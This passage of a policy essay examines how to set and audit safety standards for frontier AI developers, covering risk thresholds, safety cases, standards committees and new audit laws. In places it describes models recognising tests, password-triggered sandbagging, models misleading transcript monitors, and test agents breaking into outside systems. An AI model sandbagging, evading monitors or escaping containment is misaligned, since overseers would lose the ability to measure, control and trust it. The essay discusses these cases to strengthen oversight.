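Rounding up from one company to two lowers the requirement by a quarter, and following the act's rule for small categories more than halves it. If the field includes only the five leaders in model capability, the best five are again the whole field. With only one or two companies in the benchmark, one company can change every other developer's duty by revising its framework. Top Runner's officials recognised a related problem. When a category has only one or two models, they exclude some unusually efficient products because it is difficult to set a target from so few models.

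A percentage of top performers therefore suits factories much better than frontier developers. Germany's "state of the art" standard fits a small field better because it requires only one good demonstration that a method works, not a ranking of developers. A fixed floor works equally well in a field of any size, but it matters more in a small one because the standard can fall after only a few companies relax their practices. Excluding a firm's own conduct is worthwhile if a drafter insists on an average, but it adds little if the standard already has a floor and uses outside methods.

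Stricter comparisons raise a concern about competition. Germany's Federal Administrative Court held in 2015 that a demanding state-of-the-art requirement created no competitive disadvantage because it applied to every company in the industry. Heselhaus points out that this reasoning overlooks foreign competitors. A frontier developer can make the same complaint if foreign companies sell similar models without the safeguards. The complaint has some force where customers can easily switch, but less where the rule covers every model sold in the jurisdiction, as the EU's does, because foreign developers must then comply to sell there.

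An AI safety clause could require "the most effective measure against the named harm that any developer, research institution or comparable industry has shown to work, and never less protection than the best developer provided on the date of enactment". Under that clause, OpenAI's monitoring of its coding work would have been evidence against any developer that ran hacking tests without live monitoring, including OpenAI. The developer could still have won its case by showing that this kind of monitoring did not work for hacking tests.

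## Setting the level from outside the industry

Even a clause that counts methods from research and other industries is based on methods already shown to work. If none works well enough yet, developers can comply and still leave the risk too high. An external benchmark is based instead on the harm it is meant to prevent. A public body can set one by specifying a result, limiting the probability of a harm, prescribing measures, or requiring a safety argument that an outside reviewer must accept.

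### Stating the result and how to measure it

A performance-based rule written to address the 2026 incidents might require that no model under test gain unauthorised access to a computer outside the test environment. One developer could comply by running its tests on machines with no network connection, and another by keeping a connection and monitoring it closely.

Cary Coglianese, an American scholar of regulation, and David Lazer argue in *Management-Based Regulation* (2003) that the choice of rule depends mainly on whether the regulator can measure the result and whether the regulated companies are alike. If the regulator can measure the result at reasonable cost, a performance-based rule is suitable. If it can't, but the companies are similar, it can prescribe a technology. If the result is hard to measure and the companies also differ, Coglianese and Lazer favour requiring each company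 to analyse its own risks and plan for them. California's requirement to write a safety framework is of this last kind.

Regulators can measure some harms from frontier AI directly, but not others. A network break-in usually leaves traces in logs, so a regulator with access to them can measure it. But a regulator can't wait to see whether a model helps someone start an epidemic. It has to measure something earlier, such as the share of dangerous requests that get past the model's safeguards. How well the rule works then depends on how closely that share tracks the risk of an epidemic.

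Rare events are hard to measure even when each one is easy to recognise. Under the earlier criterion of one break-in per million test runs, a developer with no break-ins would need about 3 million runs to show with 95% confidence that it meets the criterion, which would take 30 years at 100,000 runs a year. The regulator could test the safeguards separately instead. About 30,000 runs without a failure would show that isolation fails at most once in 10,000 runs, and 299 staged escapes, all caught, would show that the monitor stops at least 99%. The developer could finish both tests within four months. The regulator would also have to look for weaknesses that defeat both safeguards at once.

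A company can also pass a test without achieving the result the test is meant to check. American regulators measured car emissions in a laboratory, where the car's wheels turned on rollers and the driver followed a published pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to recognise this procedure from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The pollution controls worked fully during the test but much less on the road. In 2013, researchers at West Virginia University put portable instruments in several diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company admitted the deception in September 2015.

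In *The Law of the Test* (2017), Coglianese and Jennifer Nash compare the Volkswagen case with an earlier one involving American truck engines in the 1990s, whose software also kept emissions low in the official test and let them rise on the highway. The Environmental Protection Agency settled with seven engine makers in 1998, yet Volkswagen could still exploit a predictable laboratory test for cars years later. A performance-based rule lets a company choose its methods, and the company has good reason to choose ones that do well on the test, because the test determines whether it complies.

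Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software to detect emissions tests, whereas a language model may learn to recognise a test without anyone intending it. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025) gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were tests. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and the human comparison group scored 0.92, though newer models may do better.

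A model that recognises a test won't necessarily behave differently in it, but a dishonest developer could train it to do so. In *AI Sandbagging* (2024), van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues trained models to hide particular abilities unless the prompt contained a password. This is close to what Volkswagen did, since the model would appear harmless to a regulator without the password. Models can also mistake a real situation for a test, as some of Anthropic's did when they explained away evidence that they were on the real internet. A model that is careful only when it believes a situation is real can cause harm if it makes this mistake.

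A regulator should therefore also measure results in real use, as the West Virginia researchers did. It could sample real conversations and compare the safeguards' failure rate there with their failure rate in tests. If 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests succeeds in the developer's tests but 1 in 50 succeeds in real use, the twentyfold gap is a reason to distrust the tests, whatever caused it. Unannounced tests with unpublished tasks would make it harder for developers to prepare, although the model may still recognise that it is being tested. Sampling conversations intrudes on users' privacy, and it can't show how a model would behave in a situation that has never come up.

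### Limiting the probability of a harm

A public body can also set the highest acceptable probability of a specified harm. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), the UK's Health and Safety Executive says that an industrial activity should normally expose a member of the public to a risk of death of no more than one in 10,000 per year. Nuclear and aviation regulators have long used numerical goals for the frequency of severe accidents.

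A threshold for frontier AI would have to cover all developers together, because the public faces the combined risk. Suppose a government defines the harm as an attack that kills at least 1,000 people and that the attackers could not have carried out without an AI model's help. It decides to tolerate a one in 10,000 chance of such an attack per year. If five developers get equal shares and their risks are independent, the limit for each developer, p, follows from

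1 − (1 − p)^5 = 1/10,000

Each developer's limit comes to almost exactly 1 in 50,000 per year, the same as dividing the government's total limit by five. Dividing this way keeps the total risk within the limit even when developers' failures are connected, for example because they use the same testing company. The chance that at least one developer's model contributes to an attack can never exceed the sum of the individual chances.

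The government also has to decide how to divide the total. If it holds back a fifth for new companies, each existing developer's limit tightens to 1 in 62,500. If it holds nothing back and five more developers enter the market, the limit becomes 1 in 100,000, so the original five have to strengthen their safeguards because of other companies' decisions. Equal shares also reward a developer for splitting into two companies.

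Each developer then has to show that it stays within its limit. One might estimate that ten groups a year will seek its models' help with such an attack, that its safeguards fail against one group in 100, and that a group which gets help succeeds one time in 1,000:

10 × 1/100 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 10,000

This is five times the limit. The developer could comply by improving its safeguards until they fail against only one group in 500.

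Nobody knows these three numbers with much confidence. If each could be ten times too high or too low, the true probability could be anywhere from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10. Independent errors would partly cancel out, but the plausible range would still run from about 1 in 540,000 to 1 in 185, so the same developer could be far below its limit or far above it. Experience can't narrow the range enough either. One developer would have to operate for about 150,000 years without an attack, or five developers for 30,000 years each, to show with 95% confidence that the risk from each is below 1 in 50,000 per year. A developer that wants to release a model can therefore choose the favourable end of every range, and a regulator would struggle to prove it wrong.

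The estimates are weak partly because developers may not have listed the ways an attack could happen, and they can't add up the probabilities of scenarios they haven't thought of. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, by Ziosi and colleagues, describes methods for anticipating misuse as immature, since what a frontier model can do depends on the prompts, tools and other software that people combine with it. The paper adds that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

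Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, therefore recommend using such figures indirectly. A company would use its risk threshold to help set capability thresholds, then base most decisions on capabilities, which are easier to measure. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most appropriate bodies to define the risk thresholds, and would give the thresholds a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable.

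Pistillo proposes making capability thresholds more precise. Standards bodies would list "precursory capabilities", the smaller skills that a model needs before it can do something dangerous. For example, a model has to be able to find an unknown software flaw before it can use one to escape from a sandbox. A regulator could require stronger containment as soon as a model can find such flaws, without estimating the probability of an escape. The list would have to be fairly complete, since a model might gain the dangerous ability through skills that aren't on it.

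Under the EU Code, each signatory defines how much risk is acceptable. A public threshold, even an imprecise one, can take that decision away from developers. A developer could still argue about its risk estimate, but it could no longer lower its safety target when a competitor is about to release a model.

### Prescribing the measures

A rule can also name the safeguards a developer must have. The security of model weights is the most developed example because computer security specialists already know a good deal about how thieves work. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues at RAND identified 38 kinds of attack on weights and defined five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last.

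| RAND level | Attacker that the defences should withstand | Rough resources for one operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | An amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | A professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | A leading state agency in a standard operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
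| 5 | A top state agency in a top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

The hostile group that the EU Code describes closely resembles the attacker at level 3.

RAND defines each level by a result, so a law that adopted only the definitions would be performance-based. RAND also gives measures for reaching each level, such as keeping all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. A law that adopted those measures would prescribe the means. An auditor can check such measures in a few weeks, but testing the result directly at level 4 would take something like 100 skilled attackers working for a year.

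As Schuett and colleagues point out, specific rules give developers more certainty and cost less to enforce, but they can quickly go out of date and encourage companies to tick boxes. For years, for example, security rules made employees change their passwords every few months. People made small, predictable changes, and in 2017 the US standards agency NIST advised organisations to stop requiring routine changes. Companies that had followed the old rule may have had no safer accounts as a result. Even if a company implements every listed control perfectly, a thief could still get in through a supplier that the list left out.

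Feasibility is harder to judge than under a rule based on common practice. RAND expected level 5 to take years of further investment and to need help from national security agencies. If a legislature had required it immediately in 2024, developers would have had to stop training frontier models or break the law. A legislature might want to stop the training of a sufficiently dangerous model, but it should decide that openly rather than do so by accident when copying a list.

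Somebody also has to decide which models need which level. Google DeepMind's framework already recommends one of RAND's levels for each dangerous capability it covers. The levels come from outside the industry, but the company chooses which one applies to each capability and can revise its choice. A law that adopted RAND's levels but let developers choose among them would still let developers determine how strong their protection has to be.

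### Requiring a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil and gas installations after the 1988 Piper Alpha platform explosion killed 167 people. The operator writes the case, and the regulator has to accept it before the installation can operate. This process uses the operator's knowledge but leaves the regulator to decide whether the argument is good enough.

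Suppose a developer wants to run 100,000 hacking tests in the coming year and claims that they will cause at most one break-in per decade. It argues that isolation fails no more than once in 10,000 runs, that a live monitor detects at least 99% of those failures, and that the monitor stops a run before the model reaches an outside system. It supports each claim with evidence such as records of earlier runs, results of staged escapes and measured response times. A reviewer looking for flaws might ask whether the staged escapes included a model that believed it was in a simulation, because Anthropic found that such reasoning misled the monitors it uses to review transcripts after a run. The reviewer might also ask whether one configuration error could disable both isolation and the monitor. If the developer has no good answer, the reviewer rejects the case and the tests do not start.

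Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) distinguish four kinds of argument in *Safety Cases*. A developer can argue that its model is unable to cause the harm, that control measures would stop it, that the model is trustworthy enough not to try, or that credible AI advisers judge it to be safe. The argument from inability is the simplest, but it fails as models improve. After the Hugging Face break-in, a developer could hardly use that argument for hacking tests with its most capable models. The other three need evidence about safeguards or how a model behaves when nobody is watching, which is much harder to obtain.

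Pistillo wants developers to commit in their frameworks to making safety cases at several milestones in development and deployment, and to adjusting their safeguards to the confidence each case justifies. In September 2026, OpenAI said that safety cases should precede further frontier training runs, which would move the review much earlier. A case due only at release would have come too late to prevent the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during testing, and the agent that got past OpenAI's internet restrictions that September was still in training.

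Before a training run, there is no finished model to test, so the evidence has to come from earlier or smaller models, forecasts of the new model's abilities, and checks on the training environment. Because the forecasts may be wrong, the developer should have to show that it could contain a model more capable than it expects. A second case would have to cover release, when the actual model can be tested. One developer's statement also does not oblige its competitors to do the same. Without a reviewer who can refuse a case, the developer would be approving its own argument.

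A poor safety case can give false reassurance. In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. *The Nimrod Review* (Haddon-Cave, 2009) found that the aircraft's safety case should have identified the danger but had become a paperwork exercise. The people responsible assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for about 30 years, and an independent adviser supported the work without checking it properly. A reviewer of AI safety cases could make the same mistake by accepting a safeguard because every developer has used it for years without a known incident.

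Outside review doesn't settle how safe is safe enough either. If the developer defines "acceptably safe", the reviewer can only check whether the developer has met its own definition. If the reviewer compares each safety case with those of other developers, common practice becomes the benchmark again. A safety case therefore works best alongside a public risk threshold. The threshold sets the acceptable level of risk, and the safety case lays out the developer's estimates so that a reviewer can challenge them one at a time.

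### Europe's standards committees

Legislatures often leave the technical detail of an outside benchmark to standards bodies, whose committees draw many of their members from companies. Under the EU's AI Act, following a harmonised standard, one that the Commission has requested and officially recognised, creates a presumption of compliance. Because of this presumption, Veale and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) predicted in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* that much of the real rule-making would happen in the standards bodies.

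In May 2023, the Commission asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to write standards for the Act, a task handled by their joint committee on AI, JTC 21. The request covers high-risk AI systems, such as software for screening job applicants, and not the frontier models that the Code of Practice covers. But the Act also provides for harmonised standards for frontier models, and providers can rely on the Code until one exists. JTC 21's work is therefore the best available evidence of how such a standard might come about.

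The committee missed its original deadline of April 2025, and the work ran into 2026. In November 2025 the Commission cited the missing standards when it proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems, and the EU then postponed them. The delay is partly understandable, because the Commission asked for standards on subjects such as accuracy, robustness and risk management before the field had settled on how to measure them, and the experts had to reach consensus across many countries and interests. A standard based on common practice would at least have given companies something to follow in the meantime.

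Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, examined JTC 21's membership in *Bias baked in* (2025). Of the 143 members it counted, 55% represented companies or consultancies and 9% came from civil society. Companies can pay employees to attend years of meetings, but a small charity may have no one to spare. If most of the people drafting a standard know a safeguard from their own workplaces, they are likely to regard it as reasonable, and they may resist one that none of their employers uses. The committee could then turn common practice into an official standard even though the law never mentions it.

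The count doesn't measure how much influence the companies had. It includes businesses that only use AI and consultants whose clients may be public bodies, so the share of frontier developers is much smaller than 55%. Companies also disagree with one another. For example, a hospital supplier that buys models may want stricter duties on the firms that build them. Comparing successive drafts would be more informative, because it could show whose comments weakened or strengthened a requirement.

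CEN and CENELEC defend their process as open and based on consensus. Individual experts write the drafts, but national standards bodies vote on them, and anyone can comment through those bodies during a public enquiry. European organisations representing consumers, workers, the environment and small businesses can also take part. To reach consensus, the committee must try to resolve sustained objections from any important interest, so a minority can have more influence than its number of seats suggests. The Commission assesses a standard before giving it legal effect, and under the Act it can write common specifications itself if the standards bodies fail to deliver a standard.

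This reply is fairly convincing about formal power but less so about expertise, because a consumer organisation can only object to a weak threshold if it has someone who understands the test. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that delayed drafts could be published directly after a successful enquiry vote, without the usual separate formal vote, and gave small groups of experts the job of finishing them. This may have been necessary, but it left less time for the scrutiny on which the defence relies.

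Pistillo's proposal has a similar difficulty. He wants bodies such as ISO, NIST, CEN and CENELEC to standardise the list of precursory capabilities, since their committees include academics and governments as well as companies. In the meantime, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own association, could reach a preliminary consensus, which would save time and draw on the people who know the models best. But a committee that receives a finished draft from the industry may spend its meetings amending it instead of asking what the risk requires. To reduce this problem, a public body could define the harm and the tolerable risk before industry experts propose how to measure them.

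### Australia's plan

Australia intends to write its AI standards inside government. The Prime Minister's July 2026 media release, *AI in Australia's interests*, announced a set of Australian Standards for AI "with our values as the benchmark". A new Office of AI in the prime minister's department will draft them, and the government expected to introduce legislation in early 2027, according to Information Age's *govt to introduce ai data centre laws in policy pivot*.

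In September, the Australian government learned that an OpenAI agent had breached a data portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, three months earlier. On 10 November 2026, it announced that the standards would include mandatory protections for frontier AI and that a new regulator would enforce them. Mayger (2026) reports in *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* that the government is still writing the legislation.

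*Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), a note by the law firm Piper Alderman, lists the proposed duties. Frontier AI companies would have to maintain security controls throughout development and deployment, identify and manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models, and notify the government rapidly of incidents. They would also have to publish safety and security frameworks and respond to updated standards as technology changes. According to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt 'mandatory' AI safeguards* (2026), the safeguards would apply to AI companies operating in Australia, so they would also cover foreign developers.

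These proposals provide for outside enforcement but do not yet set a required level of protection. "Maintain security controls" could mean RAND's level 2 or level 4, and a duty to manage serious risks does not specify how much risk may remain. If the legislation lets each company set these levels in its published framework, the result will resemble California's law with an evaluator added. The government describes frontier AI as "the most sophisticated models at the cutting edge", a description that also depends on what the industry has built. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement contains no specific thresholds for which companies or models the law will cover.

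Australia's AI Safety Institute would carry out the independent assessments, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. A public institute is less likely than a developer to treat common practice as sufficient, but it needs enough skilled staff to form its own view. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where those staff will come from and how the government will know they are capable. It wants the government to set clear requirements for anyone who independently tests high-risk models.

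The official review of the Medicare breach also suggested a criminal offence for companies that fail to take "reasonable steps" to prevent harm their model then causes. The government has accepted the review's 18 recommendations, though the one on criminal law only asks agencies to consider options for reform. Courts could consider what other developers do when deciding which steps were reasonable, as they do when judging reasonable care in negligence cases. If parliament wants the offence to apply when the whole industry has been careless, it could state that common practice is not by itself a defence.

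### When an outside level works better

How specific a public body's rules should be depends partly on the companies it regulates. Schuett and colleagues prefer broad principles partly because they assume that developers can cope with the uncertainty, but they accept that more specific rules may be better if their assumptions are wrong. For example, a new company without a large legal department may find a list of required controls easier to follow than a duty to be "appropriately secure".

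| Alternative | When it beats common practice | When common practice may be the better choice for now |
|---|---|---|
| Performance-based standard | The regulator can measure the result, including in real use, and the model or its developer can't easily game the test | The result is too rare or too harmful to observe, and no earlier measurement predicts it |
| Public risk threshold | A public body can define the harm and the tolerable risk, and estimates are good enough to tell clearly safe models from clearly unsafe ones | The range of plausible estimates extends far to both sides of the limit, and no measurable capability can stand in for the risk |
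| Prescribed measures | Specialists outside the industry understand the threat, the measures work for most developers, and someone updates the list | Methods are changing quickly, or developers' systems differ so much that one list would miss important weaknesses |
| Safety case with outside review | Systems differ, and a skilled reviewer has full access, a level to apply and the power to refuse | Few qualified reviewers exist, or they could only compare one developer's case with another's |

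## Auditing a developer when the criteria come from the industry

An auditor compares what a company does with some criterion, so a weak criterion leads to a weak conclusion. For frontier developers, the criterion is usually the company's own safety framework or its competitors' practice, because hardly any law sets an acceptable level of risk. An audit against the framework shows whether the developer keeps its promises, and an audit against competitors shows whether it is unusual, but neither shows whether its safeguards are enough.

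### Adherence and adequacy

Under Measure 1.3 of the EU Code, signatories assess both adherence and adequacy, and an outside auditor can divide an audit the same way.

Checking whether a company follows its framework requires different evidence from checking whether the framework is adequate. To check adherence, an auditor lists what the company promised in the framework and looks for records that it kept those promises, such as test dates, access logs and minutes of release decisions. To check adequacy, the auditor asks whether the promised measures would control a specific harm if the company carried them out perfectly.

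An auditor can find that a developer's models pose little risk and still question whether the developer followed its own policy. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Reporting both findings told readers that Anthropic might have misapplied its policy, without making the models seem more dangerous than the evidence suggested.

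The case also shows that adherence can be a matter of judgement. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra read the same investigation and Anthropic's policy and concluded that the threshold for "dramatic acceleration" of research seemed to have been crossed already. Her conclusion is firmer than METR's official "plausible", though her comment did not single out the July models. When a framework's wording is this hard to apply, an auditor should report how the developer interpreted it and whether another reasonable reading would change the result.

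### What the new audit provisions require

Illinois and California enacted audit laws in 2026, and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September.

| Instrument | Starts | Who sets the criteria | Who pays the auditor | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | 2028 | The legislature lists the framework's subjects; the developer writes the framework | The developer, but not according to the result | A summary and a redacted copy of the audit report |
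| California SB 813 | 2027, with criteria for auditors due by 2028 | A state agency sets criteria for designating auditors, who propose their own metrics and methods | The developer may pay market rates, but not according to the result | The criteria for auditors; no duty to publish an audit's findings |
| California AB 1405 | Register due by 2029 | State law, with audits conducted under "widely recognized industry standards" | Not specified; reasonable pay is allowed | A register of auditors; the audit report goes to the audited company |
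| White House Accord | September 2026 | Left to the companies | Unsettled | Unsettled |

Illinois SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their "compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section mainly requires developers to publish a framework and follow it. To judge adherence, the auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls in detail. The framework has to describe how the developer reviews the "adequacy of mitigations" before release, so the auditor can check that the review took place, but the act doesn't require the auditor to repeat the review.

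The auditor can go a little further because the same section, like SB 53, bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk. If a developer announces that its safeguards keep the risk low while its own records show the opposite, the auditor can report a possible violation. Because of the good-faith exception, this will catch only serious cases.

SB 315 also requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". The best practices here are auditors' own, and they govern how to conduct the audit, not how safe a model has to be. Auditing a frontier developer has few precedents, so the first auditors will partly create the practice by which others judge later audits.

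The auditor gets access to all reasonably necessary material, including unredacted documents, although the developer may restrict note-taking or require the auditor to read on its premises. The developer has 30 days to publish the report. It may redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The Attorney General and the state's emergency management agency can request the report, but the developer may give them a redacted copy. If the redacted passages contain the evidence on adequacy, the regulator may have to rely on the auditor's conclusion.

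California's SB 813 creates a voluntary scheme for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Under the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), the state agency that writes the criteria for these auditors must consider best practices published by AI companies, along with government and independent sources. Its working groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The agency must also revise the criteria to reflect "widely recognized industry standards" and emerging best practices. Companies could therefore influence who is qualified to audit them, though they have no veto.

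According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, an earlier version of the bill defined audits to include assessments against an "advanced safety standard", separate from compliance with state law. The enacted definition covers only controls necessary for compliance with state law. For a frontier developer, much of that law is SB 53's duty to follow its own framework, so such an audit may again test adherence to that framework. A designated auditor may still assess risk more broadly if the client agrees.

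In a press release, the Office of Senator McNerney, who wrote SB 813, describes the framework as voluntary and flexible. But developers have some reason to use it. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through the framework is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. If a jury hears that a developer passed an audit, it should also hear whether the auditor examined the safeguard that failed.

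AB 1405 regulates auditors. According to the text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), from January 2029 only registered auditors may audit controls required by California law. They can't audit their own work, negotiate for a job with the client during the audit, or assign anyone who, within the past year, had a material role at the client in the work being audited. Their report must state whether the client followed its internal safety protocols and what gaps in evidence or access limited the audit. Where appropriate, it also describes a reasonable fix for each deficiency. The act doesn't define "deficiency", so an auditor could include a safeguard that the company applied perfectly but that doesn't control the harm, though the client wouldn't have to publish that finding.

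The White House Accord is much less detailed. The Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (September 2026) reports that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) quotes the accord as encouraging companies to work with an "independent external auditor or evaluator". A company could therefore choose an evaluator, who might test one model's abilities without checking whether the company follows its framework. CNBC also found that nobody had settled how to fund these outsiders, what access they would get or who they would report to.

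### What has come of the embedded evaluators

Earlier in September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged to embed independent evaluators in his company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly endorsed the idea and promised to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company, where they can follow training and question staff, instead of testing a finished model from outside.

Anthropic's first choice of evaluator drew criticism. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic chose the consultancy Accenture and pays it directly, and Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Anthropic and Accenture already ran a joint business group. In an open letter, a group of evaluators argued that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Illinois' ban on a "financial interest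 in the other party" might exclude such a partner from the state's yearly audits, though the act doesn't define the phrase.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees office space, company hardware and about the same access to internal systems as its own risk assessment teams have. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public. Evaluators in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers still need permission to publish. They include SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report.

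METR had less freedom at OpenAI in June, when it disclosed that OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve its post on the model GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). Readers of that post could not know whether the approval requirement changed it.

Redactions can still remove most of what a reader needs. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could at least disclose this and list which important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He defended them because the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to move faster, as quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating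 AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Both reasons are plausible, but a company under review shouldn't be the only judge of them. A regulator with access to both versions could decide whether each redaction was necessary.

McCandlish also said that this assessment began well before the September pledge and is separate from it. The assessment shows what deep access can produce, but it predates the pledge, so it isn't evidence that the pledge has worked.

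OpenAI has made less visible progress so far. In October it dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive company information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. The company said it was "actively finalizing contracts" with outside assessors. It did let outsiders try to defeat its internal system for monitoring misaligned agents. According to METR's *Updates* (2026), one employee each from METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks on this and found several new vulnerabilities.

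### Four levels of assurance

Readers of an audit also need to know how thoroughly the auditor looked. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence an auditor's conclusion deserves.

| Level | What the auditor gets | What the audit can detect | What it can miss | Readiness, as estimated in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
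| 1, limited | A few weeks to a few months, access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Differences between documents and actual practice; any deliberate concealment | Possible now |
| 2, moderate | Months, with samples of logs, decision records and interviews across the company | Sloppy practice, favourable test results picked from a larger set | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
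| 3, high | Several years, full access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Continuous verification, tamper-evident logs and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Possibly late 2027 |

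Brundage and colleagues rate the best practice when they wrote as level 1. They recommend that level for frontier AI generally and level 2 for the most advanced developers. They count METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits. For that review, Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy of the report, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, written answers and interviews with key employees (METR, 2025). METR's access in October 2026 looks closer to level 2.

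The paper roughly estimates that a level 1 audit costs $300,000–$600,000 and that audits at the top two levels cost several million dollars a year. Some of its many contributors are from METR and other organisations that assess AI companies, so they have an interest in a bigger market for audits. That doesn't undermine the paper's descriptions of what each level can miss, because these mostly limit what an auditor may claim.

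The paper also warns that an audit can be right about one system but mislead readers about the company. An auditor might examine a well-protected public product while the company runs a riskier internal version. An audit limited to the public product would have missed the danger behind the 2026 break-ins, which happened during testing.

A higher audit level makes a conclusion more certain but doesn't make the criterion stricter. A level 4 audit could establish almost beyond doubt that a developer follows a framework that is far too weak. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to check companies against their own policies, applicable regulations and "industry best practices", so their scheme can also reproduce the industry's standards. But they also want auditors to be free to define their own metrics and criteria, and an auditor who does so can examine, at any level, whether a framework is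 adequate.

### Writing the opinion

Suppose a developer promises in its framework to run hacking tests offline, check the isolation before each run and review a random 5% of transcripts afterwards. Its four main competitors do the same. A regulator has decided that a developer's tests should cause at most one break-in at an outside organisation per decade.

The auditor finds that the developer made every check the framework requires in last year's 100,000 runs and reviewed 5,000 transcripts, none of which contained a break-in. The auditor then searches the network logs of all the runs, which the framework doesn't require, and finds break-ins in ten of them. Even careful reviewers could have missed these, because a random 5% sample of the runs has about a 60% chance of including none of the ten (0.95^10 ≈ 0.60).

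The auditor could write this opinion:

> The developer complied in all material respects with its safety framework. The framework is consistent with industry practice for preventing models under test from gaining unauthorised access to outside systems.

Both sentences are true, but most readers would conclude that the tests are safe. If the competitors' auditors write the same thing, five clean opinions will appear, each supported by the other four companies' practice. A better opinion would be:

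> The developer followed its framework in all 100,000 hacking tests. Its measures match those of its four main competitors, but we do not treat that as evidence that the measures are sufficient. Network logs record ten break-ins last year, a hundred times the regulator's limit of one per decade. To meet the limit, the developer needs a further safeguard that stops at least 99% of such break-ins. We did not examine tests run by outside partners.

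If no regulator has set a limit, the auditor can replace the third sentence with "No law specifies how many break-ins are acceptable" and leave out the comparison with the limit. Readers would still learn to expect about ten break-ins a year.

In Illinois, the auditor could truthfully report that this developer had substantially complied. The state's requirement to report critical safety incidents might not reveal the break-ins either, since it mostly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. The audit report could then be the only public document that mentions them, if the auditor includes them and the developer doesn't redact them.

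### Whether auditors can judge adequacy

One objection is that auditors have no authority to decide how much danger the public should accept. In Illinois, their job is to assess compliance. If an auditor fails a developer because the framework the law let it write is too weak, the developer can fairly complain that a private firm has invented a legal duty. But an auditor can estimate the remaining risk without deciding how much is acceptable. The number of break-ins in the example is a matter of fact, so an auditor can report it and leave the political decision about the limit to others.

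Financial audits are a useful comparison. Rob Ellerveld of the Transparency Coalition told a legislative hearing, in support of AB 1405, that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal. An accountant's clean opinion doesn't mean that a company is a good investment, but investors can judge that for themselves because the accounts show whether it made a profit or a loss. When an AI auditor reports only whether a developer adhered to the criteria, the public gets the auditor's opinion without the information it needs to judge the developer's safety for itself.

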